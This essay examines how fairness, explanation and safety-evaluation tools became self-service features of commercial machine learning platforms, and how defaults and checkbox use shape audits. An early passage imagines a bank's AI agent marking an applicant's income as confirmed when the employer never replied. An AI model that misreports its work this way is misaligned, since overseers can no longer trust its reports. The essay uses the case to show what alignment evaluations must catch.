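# Safety and Fairness Tools as Self-Service Features of Commercial Machine Learning Platforms

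## What the tools do and what "self-service" means

Commercial machine learning platforms are cloud services on which companies build, run and monitor models that make predictions from data. Several now include features that compare a model's decisions between groups of people, score how much each input contributed to a particular prediction, or count how often a language model gives a harmful answer. Researchers devised the methods behind these features, and for some years few people besides specialists used them. Customers can now run these features from a menu or with a few lines of code.

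With a self-service tool, the platform's engineers decide what the tool measures and choose its default settings. The customer decides whether to run it, on which model and which people, and what to do about the result. How well this division works is an empirical question, and the answer matters for any plan to offer self-service tests of whether an AI agent cheats or deceives.

### One lender, four questions

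A bank that receives thousands of loan applications a month might train a model on its records of past loans to approve or refuse each new applicant. It might later add an assistant built on a language model, which answers applicants' questions and also acts as an agent, gathering documents and filling in files.

A bias audit compares a model's outcomes or errors between groups of people. The bank might check whether the model approves women less often than men, or whether it refuses creditworthy older applicants more often than creditworthy younger ones. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper on the code library of the same name, separates allocation harms, such as a withheld loan or job, from quality-of-service harms, such as a face recognition system that fails on some skin tones. Many harms fit neither category. For example, a lender could charge every group the same ruinous interest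 rate and pass the audit. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) point out in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* that a system's purpose can be harmful whether or not its outputs are fair.

An explanation tool scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a refused applicant, it might draw a bar chart showing that low savings lowered the score a lot and a steady job raised it a little. The tool measures each contribution against a baseline, such as the average applicant, and many tools calculate the contributions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The chart describes the model and does not establish that an applicant who saved more would be more likely to repay.

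A safety evaluation tests how often a model or agent produces harmful or forbidden behaviour. For the bank's assistant, testers might write several hundred prompts, including attempts to extract another customer's details or to get help inventing an employer, and then count the failures. A second language model, called a judge model, often grades the answers. Unlike a bias audit, which can cover every applicant the bank had last year, a safety evaluation covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, so the result depends heavily on the prompts.

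An alignment evaluation is a safety evaluation that tests whether a model pursues the aims people gave it. Suppose the bank tells its agent to confirm each applicant's income with the employer before closing a file, and one employer never replies. If the agent marks the income as confirmed anyway, it has cheated, even though it has insulted nobody and leaked nothing. To catch this, the testers need a record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

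### Fairness metrics and the disparate impact ratio

A fairness metric is a formula that turns a comparison between groups into one number. The disparate impact ratio is among the best known. It divides the rate of favourable outcomes in one group by the rate in a reference group. If the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 80 of 100 from group B, the calculation is:

disparate impact ratio = (60/100) ÷ (80/100) = 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

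A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates. Subtracting the rates gives the statistical parity difference, which is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 here.

Other metrics measure errors. The equal opportunity difference compares the share of people who would repay that the model approves in each group. If 60 people in group A would repay and the model approves 57 of them, while 80 people in group B would repay and the model approves 76, both shares are 95% and the difference is zero. The model also approves three people in group A and four in group B who will default, so the total approvals are still 60 and 80. The same model on the same applicants therefore gets a perfect score on this metric and 0.75 on the other.

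More data would not remove the conflict between equal approval rates and equal error rates. Because 60 in 100 people in group A would repay, compared with 80 in 100 in group B, a model that made no errors would still approve group A at 0.75 times the rate of group B. Equalizing the approval rates would mean refusing some people who would repay or approving some who would not, and the two groups' error rates would then differ unless the model predicted no better than chance.

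Someone therefore has to choose a definition of fairness, and that choice can determine whether a system is judged fair. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions. According to the paper, the public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe over software that predicts reoffending was fundamentally a disagreement about the right metric.

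The bank's disparate impact ratio of 0.75 falls below the usual pass mark of 0.80, which comes from American employment regulation. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman et al., 2014) generalised the rule into a formal definition for algorithms, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still uses the same threshold.

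That is only evidence, and Feldman and colleagues note that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can defend it as a business necessity. The regulation also allows for numbers too small to be reliable, in a passage that *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints in full. For example, if one group gets three approvals out of four and the other gets four out of four, the ratio is also 0.75, but one more approval in the first group would raise it to 1.

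A ratio of 0.75 on American loans also carries less regulatory weight than it did when the tools first appeared. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, issued a final rule under which it will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Two organisations sued on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the hiring guidelines is under White House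 review.

### From research paper to evaluation service

Feldman and colleagues' paper was typical of the first stage, presenting a definition, an algorithm and an experiment to other researchers. Small code libraries followed, and Bellamy and colleagues list several, including FairML (2016), FairTest (2017) and Aequitas (2018). Aequitas already had a website where users could upload data for analysis, though its licence prohibited commercial use.

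AI Fairness 360, which IBM researchers described in October 2018, was an explicit attempt to move this research into industry. It is a toolkit, meaning an open-source code library of such methods. The first version gathered techniques from eight published papers and offered more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, which alter the data, the training or the predictions to reduce a measured gap. A web demonstration introduced the ideas to business staff. Using the library still required a programmer, who had to specify which outcome counted as favourable and which group as privileged.

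Fairlearn took a less direct path. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, date the project to May 2018. According to the project history in Fairlearn's *About Us*, it began as a Python package to accompany one Microsoft Research paper and contained one algorithm for reducing unfairness in yes-or-no classifiers. When the researchers took it to industry, they found that practitioners rarely had the problem it solved and commonly needed a way to assess a model in the first place. Assessment became a main component, and staff from Azure ML, Microsoft's machine learning platform, helped expand the project in the second half of 2019. By May 2020, Fairlearn had a dashboard in which the user picked a sensitive feature, such as sex or age, and a performance measure, and got charts by group. The project has been community-run since 2021.

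Toolkits became platform features at about the same time. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool of that name, which Amazon launched in December 2020. Evaluation services for language models came later. Amazon previewed one in its Bedrock service in November 2023, and Microsoft announced safety evaluations in Azure AI Studio in March 2024.

### Self-service, defaults and checkbox use

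Self-service means that the customer runs the tool alone, with no specialist to choose the test, check the set-up or interpret the output. Hardt and colleagues' stated aim is that customers should not need to be "experts in fairness and explainability, or even in ML".

Someone still has to make the specialist's decisions about which groups to compare, which metric to use and what threshold to apply. If the customer doesn't choose, a default applies. Bellamy and colleagues hold that no single metric suits every context and that choosing one takes subject expertise. If they are right, engineers who set a default metric are making that choice without knowing the customer's circumstances.

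Checkbox use is running a tool when no result it could give would change the decision. Suppose the bank has already announced that its new model will launch on Monday. On Friday an analyst runs the bias audit and saves the report to the compliance folder, but the model would go live whether the ratio was 0.95 or 0.45. This is checkbox use even if the analyst is sincere and ran the audit with great care. Balayn and colleagues use the related phrase "checkbox culture" for a habit of mind in which practitioners stop reflecting on the limits of the metrics. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone, as when a bank ignores a report that its analyst prepared thoughtfully.

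Ordinary standardisation differs from checkbox use, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve running the same test in the same form every time. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) point out in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that software teams use checklists to standardise known procedures for code review. The work is routine, but a reviewer who finds a fault can still send the code back.

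A checklist can also help by making people talk. Madaio and colleagues give the example of structural engineering, where checklists are meant to ensure that the parties to a project have met and discussed its risks, including risks that nobody could have listed in advance. They think this is a better model for AI ethics than the memory aids used in aviation and medicine, though they acknowledge that little research exists on whether the engineering checklists work. They also warn of what happened in aviation, where aircraft manufacturers often wrote the pre-flight checklists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped or bundled items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions. A series of crashes in the 1980s prompted research that traced much of the problem to the airlines' own organisation and culture.

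Deliberate deception requires an intention to mislead. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test, which US regulators made public in September 2015. The company cared very much about the test result and designed the software to produce the one it wanted. "Ethics washing", a professed commitment with no concrete action behind it, is harder to classify because, as Madaio and colleagues acknowledge, people may take part in it without knowing.

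### What kinds of evidence exist

Product papers, such as those from IBM and Amazon, are the best source on what a tool computes and whom its makers designed it for. Their customer stories are less reliable because the vendor chooses them. Problems that a vendor admits are more credible, since it has little reason to invent them. For example, Hardt and colleagues report that customers frequently misconfigured early versions of Clarify.

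Usage logs record customers' actions without relying on their memory, and they cover far more people than any interview study. But because logs only count jobs, they can show that an audit ran but not whether anyone opened the report. The count also overstates how many people chose to run an audit, since some jobs start automatically when another feature of the platform calls the tool.

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work on a task. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng et al., 2022) used this method because earlier interviews and surveys had relied on recollection. Eleven practitioners completed the exercise, which is enough to find out where people get stuck and why, but far too few to estimate how common each difficulty is. A research session also lacks the deadlines and pressure from managers that practitioners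 can face at work.

Interviews can cover the organisation in which a tool is used. Madaio and colleagues held interviews and design workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners and added an experimental element. Participants new to the toolkits described how they would build a model, took a tutorial on one toolkit, and then did a second task, so the researchers could compare their practice before and after the tutorial. The participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited through the toolkits' own discussion channels in spring 2022. They were probably more interested in fairness than the average developer, in which case any carelessness among them is likely to be worse among other developers.

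Surveys can in principle measure how widespread a practice is, but the one that Deng and colleagues ran alongside their sessions drew only 21 to 56 answers per question, too few for firm percentages. More recently, *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) examines the cognitive and behavioural factors that lead software practitioners to adopt fairness toolkits. Still, people's survey answers about their own diligence are a weak guide to checkbox use. Direct evidence would be a company's records of audits with bad results and of what it then did with the models.

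## How a research method becomes a platform feature

Clarify, the bias and explanation tool on Amazon's SageMaker platform, is the best-documented case because its engineers published what they tried, what went wrong and what they changed. Hardt and colleagues start with customers' complaints about doing the work by hand. A data scientist had to turn the company's compliance rules into code, often by leaving the platform and piecing together open-source packages, and then write more code to test the data and the model at each stage of development. The data scientist then collected screenshots of the results for the risk team, the auditors and the regulator. After launch, somebody had to repeat the tests periodically in case the incoming data had changed.

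Software can collect the results into a report without anyone making decisions on the customer's behalf, but whoever turns compliance rules into code has to decide which groups the rules protect and what counts as unequal treatment.

### From a configuration file to a drop-down menu

Amazon wanted customers to be able to use the tool without expertise in fairness or machine learning, but the first prototype still required them to make nearly all the decisions a specialist would make. Customers supplied a dataset and a configuration file, which they wrote by hand in JSON, a text format in which one misplaced bracket can make the whole file unreadable.

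Hardt and colleagues print a minimal example of about thirty lines, in which the user has to specify almost every judgement in an audit explicitly. The user names the column that holds the outcomes, the value that counts as favourable, the column that divides people into groups and the value that marks the group of concern. The user also specifies the metrics to compute and the baseline for the explanations.

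Beta customers often made mistakes when typing the file. They put wrong values in fields and could not tell which fields were optional or which had to be used together. Some errors produced a malformed file. Others, which the engineers call "soft errors", left the file valid but defined a metric with the wrong field or label.

Soft errors are more dangerous. Suppose the bank's records mark a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and the analyst enters 1 as the favourable outcome. The job runs normally but compares refusal rates, which are 40% for group A and 20% for group B. The report shows a ratio of 2.0 instead of the correct 0.75, and a hurried reader could conclude that the model favours group A.

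Amazon replaced the hand-written file with a form, or with code that builds the file automatically. The form has a drop-down menu under the instruction "Select the column to analyze for bias". AWS's *Generate Reports for Bias in Pre-training Data in SageMaker Studio* describes the no-code version, in which the user picks the column to predict, the column to analyse and the metrics, then presses "Check for bias". Users no longer need to know JSON or worry about misspelling column names. They still have to choose the groups and the favourable outcome, and they can select the wrong value from a menu.

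Clarify compares the chosen group with everyone else in the dataset, which is a judgement that is easy to miss. Google Cloud's *Introduction to model evaluation for fairness* describes the same comparison as the default on Google's platform. Suppose the bank has a third group, C, the same size as A and B, with an approval rate of 60%. Everyone outside group A then has an average approval rate of 70%, so group A's ratio is 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86, which passes the four-fifths test. The American rule requires a comparison with group B, because B has the highest rate, and on that comparison group A's ratio is still 0.75, which fails.

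The engineers also had the software infer details that users found tedious to specify, such as whether a file has a header row and whether a column holds categories or quantities. Hardt and colleagues say this works well for most customers but not for some. For example, if a bank numbers its branches from 1 to 40, the tool could mistake the branch numbers for quantities.

### Which metrics to show, and who reads the manual

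Amazon's team built in a wide range of bias metrics because the appropriate metric depends on the application; its worked example on credit data reports 19. The team had considered offering only a few so as not to overwhelm people, and for the same reason it later preselected a small set for the no-code check of training data. The sample configuration file is set to compute every metric, so a programmer who copies it gets the full list. Someone working from the menus, who probably knows less about fairness, gets Amazon's selection unless they change it.

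Preselecting a metric hides the fact that there is a choice. The other metrics are still available, but a user who doesn't know that a model can pass on one metric and fail on another has little reason to look at them.

The builders acknowledged that this choice could not be automated. "There is no way to get around this question", Hardt and colleagues write, because no one can remove every bias at once. Customers brought them business and regulatory requirements and asked how to express these in Clarify's terms. The engineers found a way to express many of them, but describe the questions as hard and the answers as different in each case. They advise building agreement among product, policy, legal and engineering staff, users and affected communities, although the menu is designed for one person to use.

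The team's biggest usability lesson was that "we cannot rely heavily on documentation", and that people should be able to try the feature without reading any. They add that they should have realized this before running usability studies. Yet the same paper relies on documentation to help customers choose a metric. According to AWS's instructions, the no-code report has an arrow beside each metric that opens an explanation, which is easier to find than a manual. But because the arrow is in the finished report, users see the explanation after they have chosen the metrics.

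Some customers did ask for more documentation on less common data formats and on models with more than two possible outcomes. But a safeguard that depends on people reading documentation will not reach many of them.

Other expert decisions were easier to build into the software. When Clarify monitors a live model for bias, the customer sets the range of acceptable values. If there are only a few new cases, a metric can fall outside that range by chance. The tool therefore calculates a 95% confidence interval around the new value and raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the range. Almost every customer would want this precaution, whatever their business, and they get it without having to understand it.

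The engineers themselves set the alert level for explanations. Clarify compares the current ranking of the inputs by importance with the ranking before launch, on a scale where 1 means no change, and raises an alert below 0.90. Hardt and colleagues give no reason for that number, and it is hard to see why it should suit a lender and a football league, both among the customers they describe, equally well.

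The last step was to have the platform write the configuration. In March 2021 Amazon connected Clarify to Autopilot, a SageMaker feature that builds, trains and tunes models automatically. Hardt and colleagues report that Autopilot's automatic configuration and the other improvements helped reduce failure rates by 75%. They do not say how much each change contributed.

That is a large gain in the share of jobs that finish, but a job that compares refusal rates by mistake also finishes, so a failure rate would not reveal the error. In addition, the Autopilot jobs that the paper counts are explanation jobs, which need a baseline but do not require anyone to decide which groups to compare. To automate a bias audit, the software would also have to choose the groups.

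### Microsoft's scorecard and IBM's automatic audit

Microsoft started from a different problem, which was too many separate tools. Besides Fairlearn, data scientists could use open-source libraries for explaining predictions, finding clusters of errors and working out what change in an applicant's details would reverse a decision. Microsoft says in its documentation that users had no central place to learn about these tools, had to rework their data to move from one to another, and found the results hard to compare or share.

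The company introduced its Responsible AI dashboard in December 2021 to bring these libraries together (Minsoo, 2022, *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*), and made it generally available on Azure in November 2022. An analyst who finds that the bank's model makes more errors on one group of applicants can open that group directly in the explanation view. This is an advantage over separate libraries, since finding a disparity is of limited use without a way to investigate its cause.

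Explanations need no set-up in the dashboard. The default method trains a simpler model to imitate the customer's model, then uses the simpler model to determine the importance of each input. Microsoft left much more of the work on fairness to the customer.

The fairness settings are part of the scorecard, a PDF summary that the customer exports from a finished dashboard. In the version that Microsoft's *Generate a Responsible AI insights in the studio UI* describes, the customer selects sensitive features such as gender, prioritises up to 20 subgroups, picks a fairness metric and enters a target value. The metric measures the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup, which avoids the problem of comparing a group with everyone else.

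However, the wizard skips its fairness step without notice if a model has no categorical features. If the bank's model used only numbers, such as income, debt and age in years, the analyst would see seven steps instead of eight and might never learn that a fairness step existed.

Minsoo notes that customers need their own expertise in the problem to set the target values. The post's example is an invented model that scores programmers to decide who gets access to a software tool, and Minsoo points out that it allocates opportunity. Yet the sample scorecard configuration sets a target for average prediction error, at most 2 points on a 10-point scale, and none for fairness. Anyone who copies the sample, as people tend to do, will get a scorecard without a fairness target.

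Target values could be a good way to keep teams from running an audit just to tick a box. In Microsoft's *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)*, a product manager gives the desired fairness and performance values to the data science team, which generates a scorecard comparing the model against them. The audit can change the release decision if the manager sets the values before anyone sees the results and intends to hold back a model that misses them.

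The order of the steps does not protect that commitment. Users generate the scorecard from an existing dashboard, so whoever enters the targets may already have seen the results. Microsoft's guidance suggests attaching the PDF to compliance reports or sharing it with colleagues "to build trust and get their approval", and a team that wants approval has a reason to choose targets its model already meets.

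The scorecard was still a preview feature in documentation from December 2025, more than three years after Minsoo's post. Microsoft's *Use Responsible AI scorecard (preview) in Azure Machine Learning* advises against using it for production workloads. The dashboard displays at most 5,000 data points, so a group that makes up 1% of the bank's applicants would be represented by only about 50 people. It also does not support models built with Azure's automated model builder, whose users are likely to include many of the customers with the least expertise.

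IBM went furthest in automating the audit. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a fairness test that customers can switch on in the settings of AutoAI, its service for building models automatically. In automatic mode, the software searches the training data for 14 attributes, including age, gender, religion and pregnancy, and tries to pick the group at risk in each. For sex, it monitors women. The test uses the disparate impact ratio, with a default threshold of 80, meaning 0.80. The customer still has to specify which outcome is favourable, the setting the analyst got wrong in the refusal example.

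Automatic detection works only in English, and IBM warns that it may miss a column with unusual values. A Spanish bank with a column headed "sexo" could therefore run the test without comparing men and women. The customer can choose the groups manually but has to notice the omission first.

AutoAI can also choose between models using a score that combines accuracy with the disparate impact ratio. It treats any ratio between 0.9 and 1.11 as acceptable and lowers the score of a model outside that range. A model with a ratio of 0.85 would therefore pass the fairness test at its default setting but still lose points in the search. A customer who accepts the defaults will not learn that the product applies two different standards.

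The same company also sells watsonx.governance, which has nearly the opposite design. It monitors models after launch, and IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations* (2025) tells customers to specify the favourable outcomes, the features to examine and a minimum sample size. How much judgement a package leaves to its user is therefore a product decision, which one vendor can make differently for different buyers.

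DataRobot, another seller of automated machine learning, offers a middle ground between a default fairness metric and an open choice. Users pick one of five metrics, and those who are unsure can press "Help me choose" and answer a series of questions, each based on the previous answer. The tool then recommends a metric, with a warning that it may not be the correct one. The questionnaire at least makes users think about the application before they see a fairness score.

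### One product for every customer

*Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) argues that interface design is only part of the problem, because what counts as fair depends on the use, the place and the people affected. A cloud company sells the same product to as many customers as it can, usually without knowing what they will do with it. It therefore has to make assumptions about their circumstances, which will be wrong for some of them. Because so many organisations use the same service, a mistake in it also affects more of them than a mistake in one company's own system would.

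They sort AI services by how much control the customer keeps:

| Type of service | What the customer controls | Intended users | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated model-building platform | The training data and some settings | Data scientists and developers with some knowledge of AI | Azure's model builder, IBM AutoAI |
| AI model behind a programming interface | Little or nothing beyond the data sent in | Developers, with or without knowledge of AI | Face analysis, translation |
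| Fully managed service | Almost nothing | Business staff, including those without technical training | Candidate screening, radiology |

In a test of the model-building platforms, Azure's service built models on three datasets that fairness researchers commonly use and selected the best one by predictive performance alone. On a German credit dataset, the model it selected was up to 12% more biased between men and women than another it had built. Fairer alternatives were often only slightly less accurate. Azure's users could choose a different model, but Google's service at the time supplied only the one it had selected.

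The researchers measured fairness by statistical parity difference, also called demographic parity difference. A metric based on errors might have ranked the models differently. The result is good evidence that a platform which optimises only for accuracy can pass over fairer models, but it does not show that Azure's choice was wrong for any particular lender. The researchers' own view implies that it could not, because nobody had specified the lender.

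Their test of age-estimation services shows that an audit comparing only racial groups can miss large differences in error. They tested services from Amazon, Baidu, Face++ and Microsoft on photographs and found no obvious differences between racial groups. When they also divided people by age, they found that Amazon's average error was almost 20 years for Asian people aged 60 and over, compared with about 5 years for younger Asian people.

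Some evidence about fully managed services comes from earlier research into companies that sell hiring software. Every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness referred to the American four-fifths rule, although the EU and the UK have no equivalent. AutoAI's default threshold of 80 matches the American rule, so a European bank that keeps the default applies a standard that is not in any European law.

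In 2023 Lewicki and colleagues objected that IBM's platform offered only the disparate impact ratio. That complaint is now out of date, since IBM's *Evaluation metrics* lists ten fairness metrics for watsonx.governance, including differences in several kinds of error rate. But they also expected that a longer list would not be enough, because even experienced practitioners find it difficult to choose among metrics. Clarify's history supports this, since Amazon's wide range of metrics led directly to the preselected set.

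Their argument is weaker for the bias tools on these platforms than for a hiring service that hides its fairness metric. A customer of Clarify or Azure can change the groups and the metric, and knows things about its own business that Amazon and Microsoft do not. The argument applies in full only when the customer keeps the default settings, and we cannot tell from product documents how many do.

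The vendor of a general-purpose AI model knows even less about how it will eventually be used. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that regulators should not impose one fairness requirement on every provider, such as selection rates within 80% of each other. It recommends that providers disclose whom they supply and study how their development decisions affect fairness. The companies that deploy the models would run the evaluations, because they are closer to the people affected. Under this approach, a bank could use a packaged test from its model provider, but could not substitute the provider's result for its own.

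### Would customers run audits without the package?

The main reply to the one-size-fits-all argument is that most customers would otherwise run no audit. The manual procedure that Amazon's customers described makes this easy to believe, as do the running times. Hardt and colleagues found that explaining 100,000 predictions took more than 13 hours on a single machine, and their engineers cut this to 3 hours and 17 minutes by using two machines. A bias audit of a million cases took 14 minutes and cost 13 cents. At that price, the main obstacles are the expertise and programming required, and the package supplies much of both.

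Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* explains how customers can replace it by computing the bias metrics in their own code from the published formulas, installing the explanation library separately, and connecting both to other Amazon services for storage, scheduling and alerts. AWS accurately describes the metrics as "standardized arithmetic". A bank with a data science team could do this work, but a small lender whose staff had relied on the drop-down menu might well not do it.

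Lewicki and colleagues accept that AI services can make the technology cheaper and available to far more organisations, but no one has shown that they do the same for audits. Hardt and colleagues do not report how many customers audited their models before Clarify existed, and Lewicki and colleagues note that little research had examined how customers use such services.

The reply is also stronger for some parts of a package than for others. Removing JSON, calculating a confidence interval and cutting the running time make an audit more likely without deciding what fairness means for the customer. A preselected metric or automatically chosen group does set that meaning, at least for customers who keep it. Defending these defaults requires arguing that a possibly unsuitable audit is better than none.

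An automatic comparison of men and women can help a lender that would otherwise have checked nothing, since it might reveal that the model approves women half as often as men. But a lender that would have hired a specialist could instead see a ratio of 0.86, measured against everyone else, attach the PDF to its compliance report and investigate no further.

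## Who runs the tools, and what makes them do so

Whether a packaged audit helps or harms therefore depends partly on who runs it and why. Amazon has published some figures for Clarify. In the first few months after the launch, Hardt and colleagues report, 36% of jobs computed bias metrics and 64% computed explanations. A job is a single run of the tool. Some jobs evaluated data or a model that the customer was still working on, and others monitored a model already in use:

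| Of every 100 Clarify jobs | Evaluation | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias metrics | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Explanations | 43 | 21 | 64 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

A single customer can account for many of these jobs, because monitoring runs on a schedule that the customer sets, as often as every hour. A bank that checked its model for bias hourly would run 720 jobs in a 30-day month, the same number as 720 lenders that each ran one audit before launch. Hardt and colleagues may be right that the large share of monitoring jobs is a sign that customers had reached a mature stage, with models that had passed their checks and gone live, but a few customers with frequent schedules could produce the same share.

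Monitoring at least requires someone to set a schedule and a range of acceptable values, but the jobs then run whether or not anyone reads the alerts. The 15% of bias jobs run during evaluation come closest to an analyst deliberately auditing a model, though some were probably repeat runs on the same data. The paper gives no totals, so 15% could mean a few hundred audits or many thousands. It also doesn't report what share of the models on SageMaker were ever audited.

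### Explanations that nobody may have requested

Autopilot, the automatic model builder that also configures the explanation job, accounted for 54% of explanation jobs. An analyst at the bank who uploads last year's loans and asks Autopilot for a model that predicts default can get a chart of the most important inputs without having set one up. The job is counted whether the analyst chose Autopilot to get the chart or never looked at it. Hardt and colleagues do not say whether customers had to request the explanation.

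If the figures cover the same period, Autopilot accounts for about 35 of every 100 Clarify jobs (54% of the 64 explanation jobs). Excluding those leaves 29 explanation jobs and 36 bias jobs, so customers outside Autopilot would have run bias metrics more often than explanations. The periods may not match, since Autopilot began to use Clarify only in March 2021. Even so, the 64% share for explanations is poor evidence that customers wanted them more than bias audits.

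An explanation that nobody requested can still be useful. The analyst might notice in the chart that the branch number influences the prediction more than the applicant's income does. But the 54% mostly reflects a design decision at Amazon, so it is weak evidence of what customers were looking for.

Both customers whose work the paper describes in detail wanted explanations. The lender Zopa used Clarify on a model that detects fraud. Its data scientists checked which inputs mattered overall and, for each suspicious application, told the underwriter which inputs had contributed most to the model's prediction. The DFL, which runs Germany's top football league, used Clarify on a model that estimates the chance of a shot becoming a goal. For one Borussia Dortmund goal, the model had put the chance at 18%, about twice the average, and Clarify attributed this to the lack of pressure from defenders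 and the short distance to the goal.

Neither story includes a bias audit. The two may not be typical, but they suggest why explanations win support more easily inside a company. An explanation shows an underwriter where to look in a suspicious application, so it is useful the same day. A bias audit would benefit applicants most, but they do not work at the lender and cannot find out whether it ran one.

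### Complaints and volunteers

Usage figures cannot show why a team decided to check for bias. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked practitioners about this in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, about two years before Clarify's launch. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none.

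The industry as a whole may well have cared less about fairness than the people interviewed did. The researchers sought out teams whose products had already appeared in news stories about unfairness, and asked contacts to pass the invitation on. They acknowledge that this may have brought in unusually motivated people. Many others declined because they feared their company's name would leak to the press.

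Interviewees often said that their teams learned of serious problems from customer complaints or bad publicity. A software engineer who worked on image classification said that after releasing a model, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was at least "very accurate" that their team often discovered serious issues only after a system was in use. The same teams looked for security weaknesses before anyone complained.

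Waiting for complaints works somewhat when a product's mistakes are visible, as when a captioning system labels a female doctor as a nurse. It works much worse for a bank's loan model, because a woman who is refused a loan cannot tell that the model would have approved a man with the same savings and income. Even if she complains, she has no evidence of a pattern, and the bank has no particular reason to look for one. A team that audits only after complaints will therefore tend to miss the models for which the disparate impact ratio is most useful.

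Teams that looked for problems early often did so because one person cared. Most interviewees told Holstein and colleagues that their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness, and that they often did it on their own time and initiative. Some wanted measurements mainly to convince colleagues that a problem existed. A manager on a translation product said that a hundred examples of the same failure would make it much easier to get people to accept and solve the problem.

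A packaged tool helps an employee who suspects a problem and has a free afternoon but could not have written the code for an audit. They can select a column from a menu and bring the resulting number to the next meeting. The audit still depends on that employee being at the company and assigned to the project.

Routine fairness testing was rare. Holstein and colleagues asked roughly a quarter of their respondents about it. Of these, 23% said it was at least very accurate that their team had fairness metrics or performance targets, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests. One interviewee explained that a developer follows a type of checklist for accuracy when building a model but has nothing similar for fairness.

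Some teams that wanted to run an audit could not, because they didn't know who belonged to which group. Companies that sell software to American schools, for example, are usually not allowed to collect pupils' race or sex. A data scientist in automated hiring described a home-made program, the "SETHtimator", that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team decided not to use it because it was full of bugs. Of the respondents who answered a question about tools for auditing without individual demographic data, 70% said such tools would be at least very useful. Clarify's drop-down menu doesn't help these teams, because it lists only the columns already in their data.

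### Requests from above

By 2022, when *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* appeared, practitioners could choose among AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, Clarify and others, but audits were still not routine among the people who answered the paper's survey. Of 31 respondents, five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none and 11 were not sure. The 11 can probably be counted with the 15 for practical purposes, since a process that staff have never heard of will not prompt them to run anything.

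These people had more reason than most to know, because the researchers advertised the survey partly in online communities devoted to machine learning fairness and aimed it at practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work. However, the numbers are small, and Holstein and colleagues asked different questions of a different sample, so we cannot tell from the two surveys whether practice improved in between.

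The survey also found that 22 of 24 respondents considered stakeholder demand important in the decision to test for fairness, though "stakeholder" could mean a manager, a customer or an investor. In the comments, one respondent mentioned concerns "raised by superiors", and another said that a significant problem would lead the team to request more time and budget. Respondents seem to have considered the law as well. Asked whom they would involve in a fairness issue, 21 of 27 picked legal and regulatory experts, and 20 picked experts in the business itself.

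When senior managers demand an audit, it gets started, but it may not be careful. Of the same 24 respondents, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution. Ten said their organisation would not provide enough time and resources to deal with a fairness concern, while eleven said it would. If the bank's head of lending asks on Wednesday whether the new model is fair and expects an answer on Friday, the analyst will probably run whatever tool the platform offers with its default settings. The head of lending may then be content with any number that looks respectable.

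Curiosity was another common motive. When the survey asked why people would explore a toolkit, 32 of 39 respondents said they wanted to learn about fairness concepts and terminology, and 27 wanted to learn how people usually deal with fairness problems. This makes any usage figure harder to interpret, because an analyst who tries out a platform's bias report on a sample dataset runs a job that looks exactly like an audit.

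### Habit

A later survey seems at first to contradict the finding about stakeholders. In September 2024 Voria and colleagues questioned 181 practitioners recruited through the research platform Prolific and screened for familiarity with fairness and its toolkits. The questionnaire, which followed a standard model of why people adopt new technology, scored each person on factors such as expected usefulness, ease of use, the opinions of people who matter to them, organisational support and habit. The researchers then estimated how strongly each score was associated with the intention to use a toolkit and with how often the person reported using one.

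Habit was the strongest predictor of use, with a published coefficient of 0.543. Two people who differed by one standard deviation in habit, but in nothing else the model measured, would differ by 0.543 standard deviations in reported use. That coefficient may be a misprint, because the average over 10,000 resamples of the data is 0.455, and the test statistic fits the lower number. Either figure is well above the 0.161 for stated intention. Expected usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention, at 0.465. Other people's opinions had no detectable effect on intention (0.011), and organisational support had no detectable effect on intention or use.

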